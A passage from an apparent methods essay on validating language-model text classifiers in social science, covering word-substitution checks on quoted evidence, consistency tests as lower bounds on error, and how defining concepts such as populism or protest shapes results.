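The more fundamental objection to the quotations is that, as Halterman and Keith caution, the explanations a model writes do not necessarily reflect how it reached its prediction. A model could decide that a sentence sounds populist, answer yes to all three questions and then pick out suitable words. This objection does not apply to the combining rule, which a computer follows exactly as written, but it does apply to the answers that go into the rule. Pita accepts that "an audited path can still be the wrong one".

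Researchers can partly check a model's answer by editing the text. If the model says yes when asked whether a sentence expresses moral blame, and quotes "betrayed" as evidence, the researcher can change that word to "met" and ask again. The answer should change to no. If it stays yes, something else in the sentence was producing it. Changing words that the model did not quote should usually make no difference. Putting each question in a separate prompt also helps, because the answer to one then cannot influence the next.

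### Consistent and still wrong

Altering the input reveals only the errors that change with it. As with two coders who disagree, the share of labels that change sets only a minimum for the average error rate. In the study by He and colleagues, that minimum was 10.6%, while the error rate against human labels was about 38%. A model that gave the same labels in both orders could have been wrong just as often.

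The expected results also depend on how the researcher defines populism. A researcher who regards every attack on a minister as populist will expect the label to stay the same when "betrayed" becomes "miscalculated the pensions of", so a classifier that detects ordinary opposition will pass the test.

*What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2026) uses simulations to show that a poorly specified concept biases later statistical results, and that neither a more accurate model nor a statistical correction can fix this alone.

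Existing datasets differ on whether labour strikes count as protests. Suppose a country's strikes rise from 10 to 40 a year while its other protests fall from 100 to 80. The annual protest count will fall from 100 to 80 if the classifier excludes strikes and rise from 110 to 120 if it includes them, yet either classifier could pass every consistency test.
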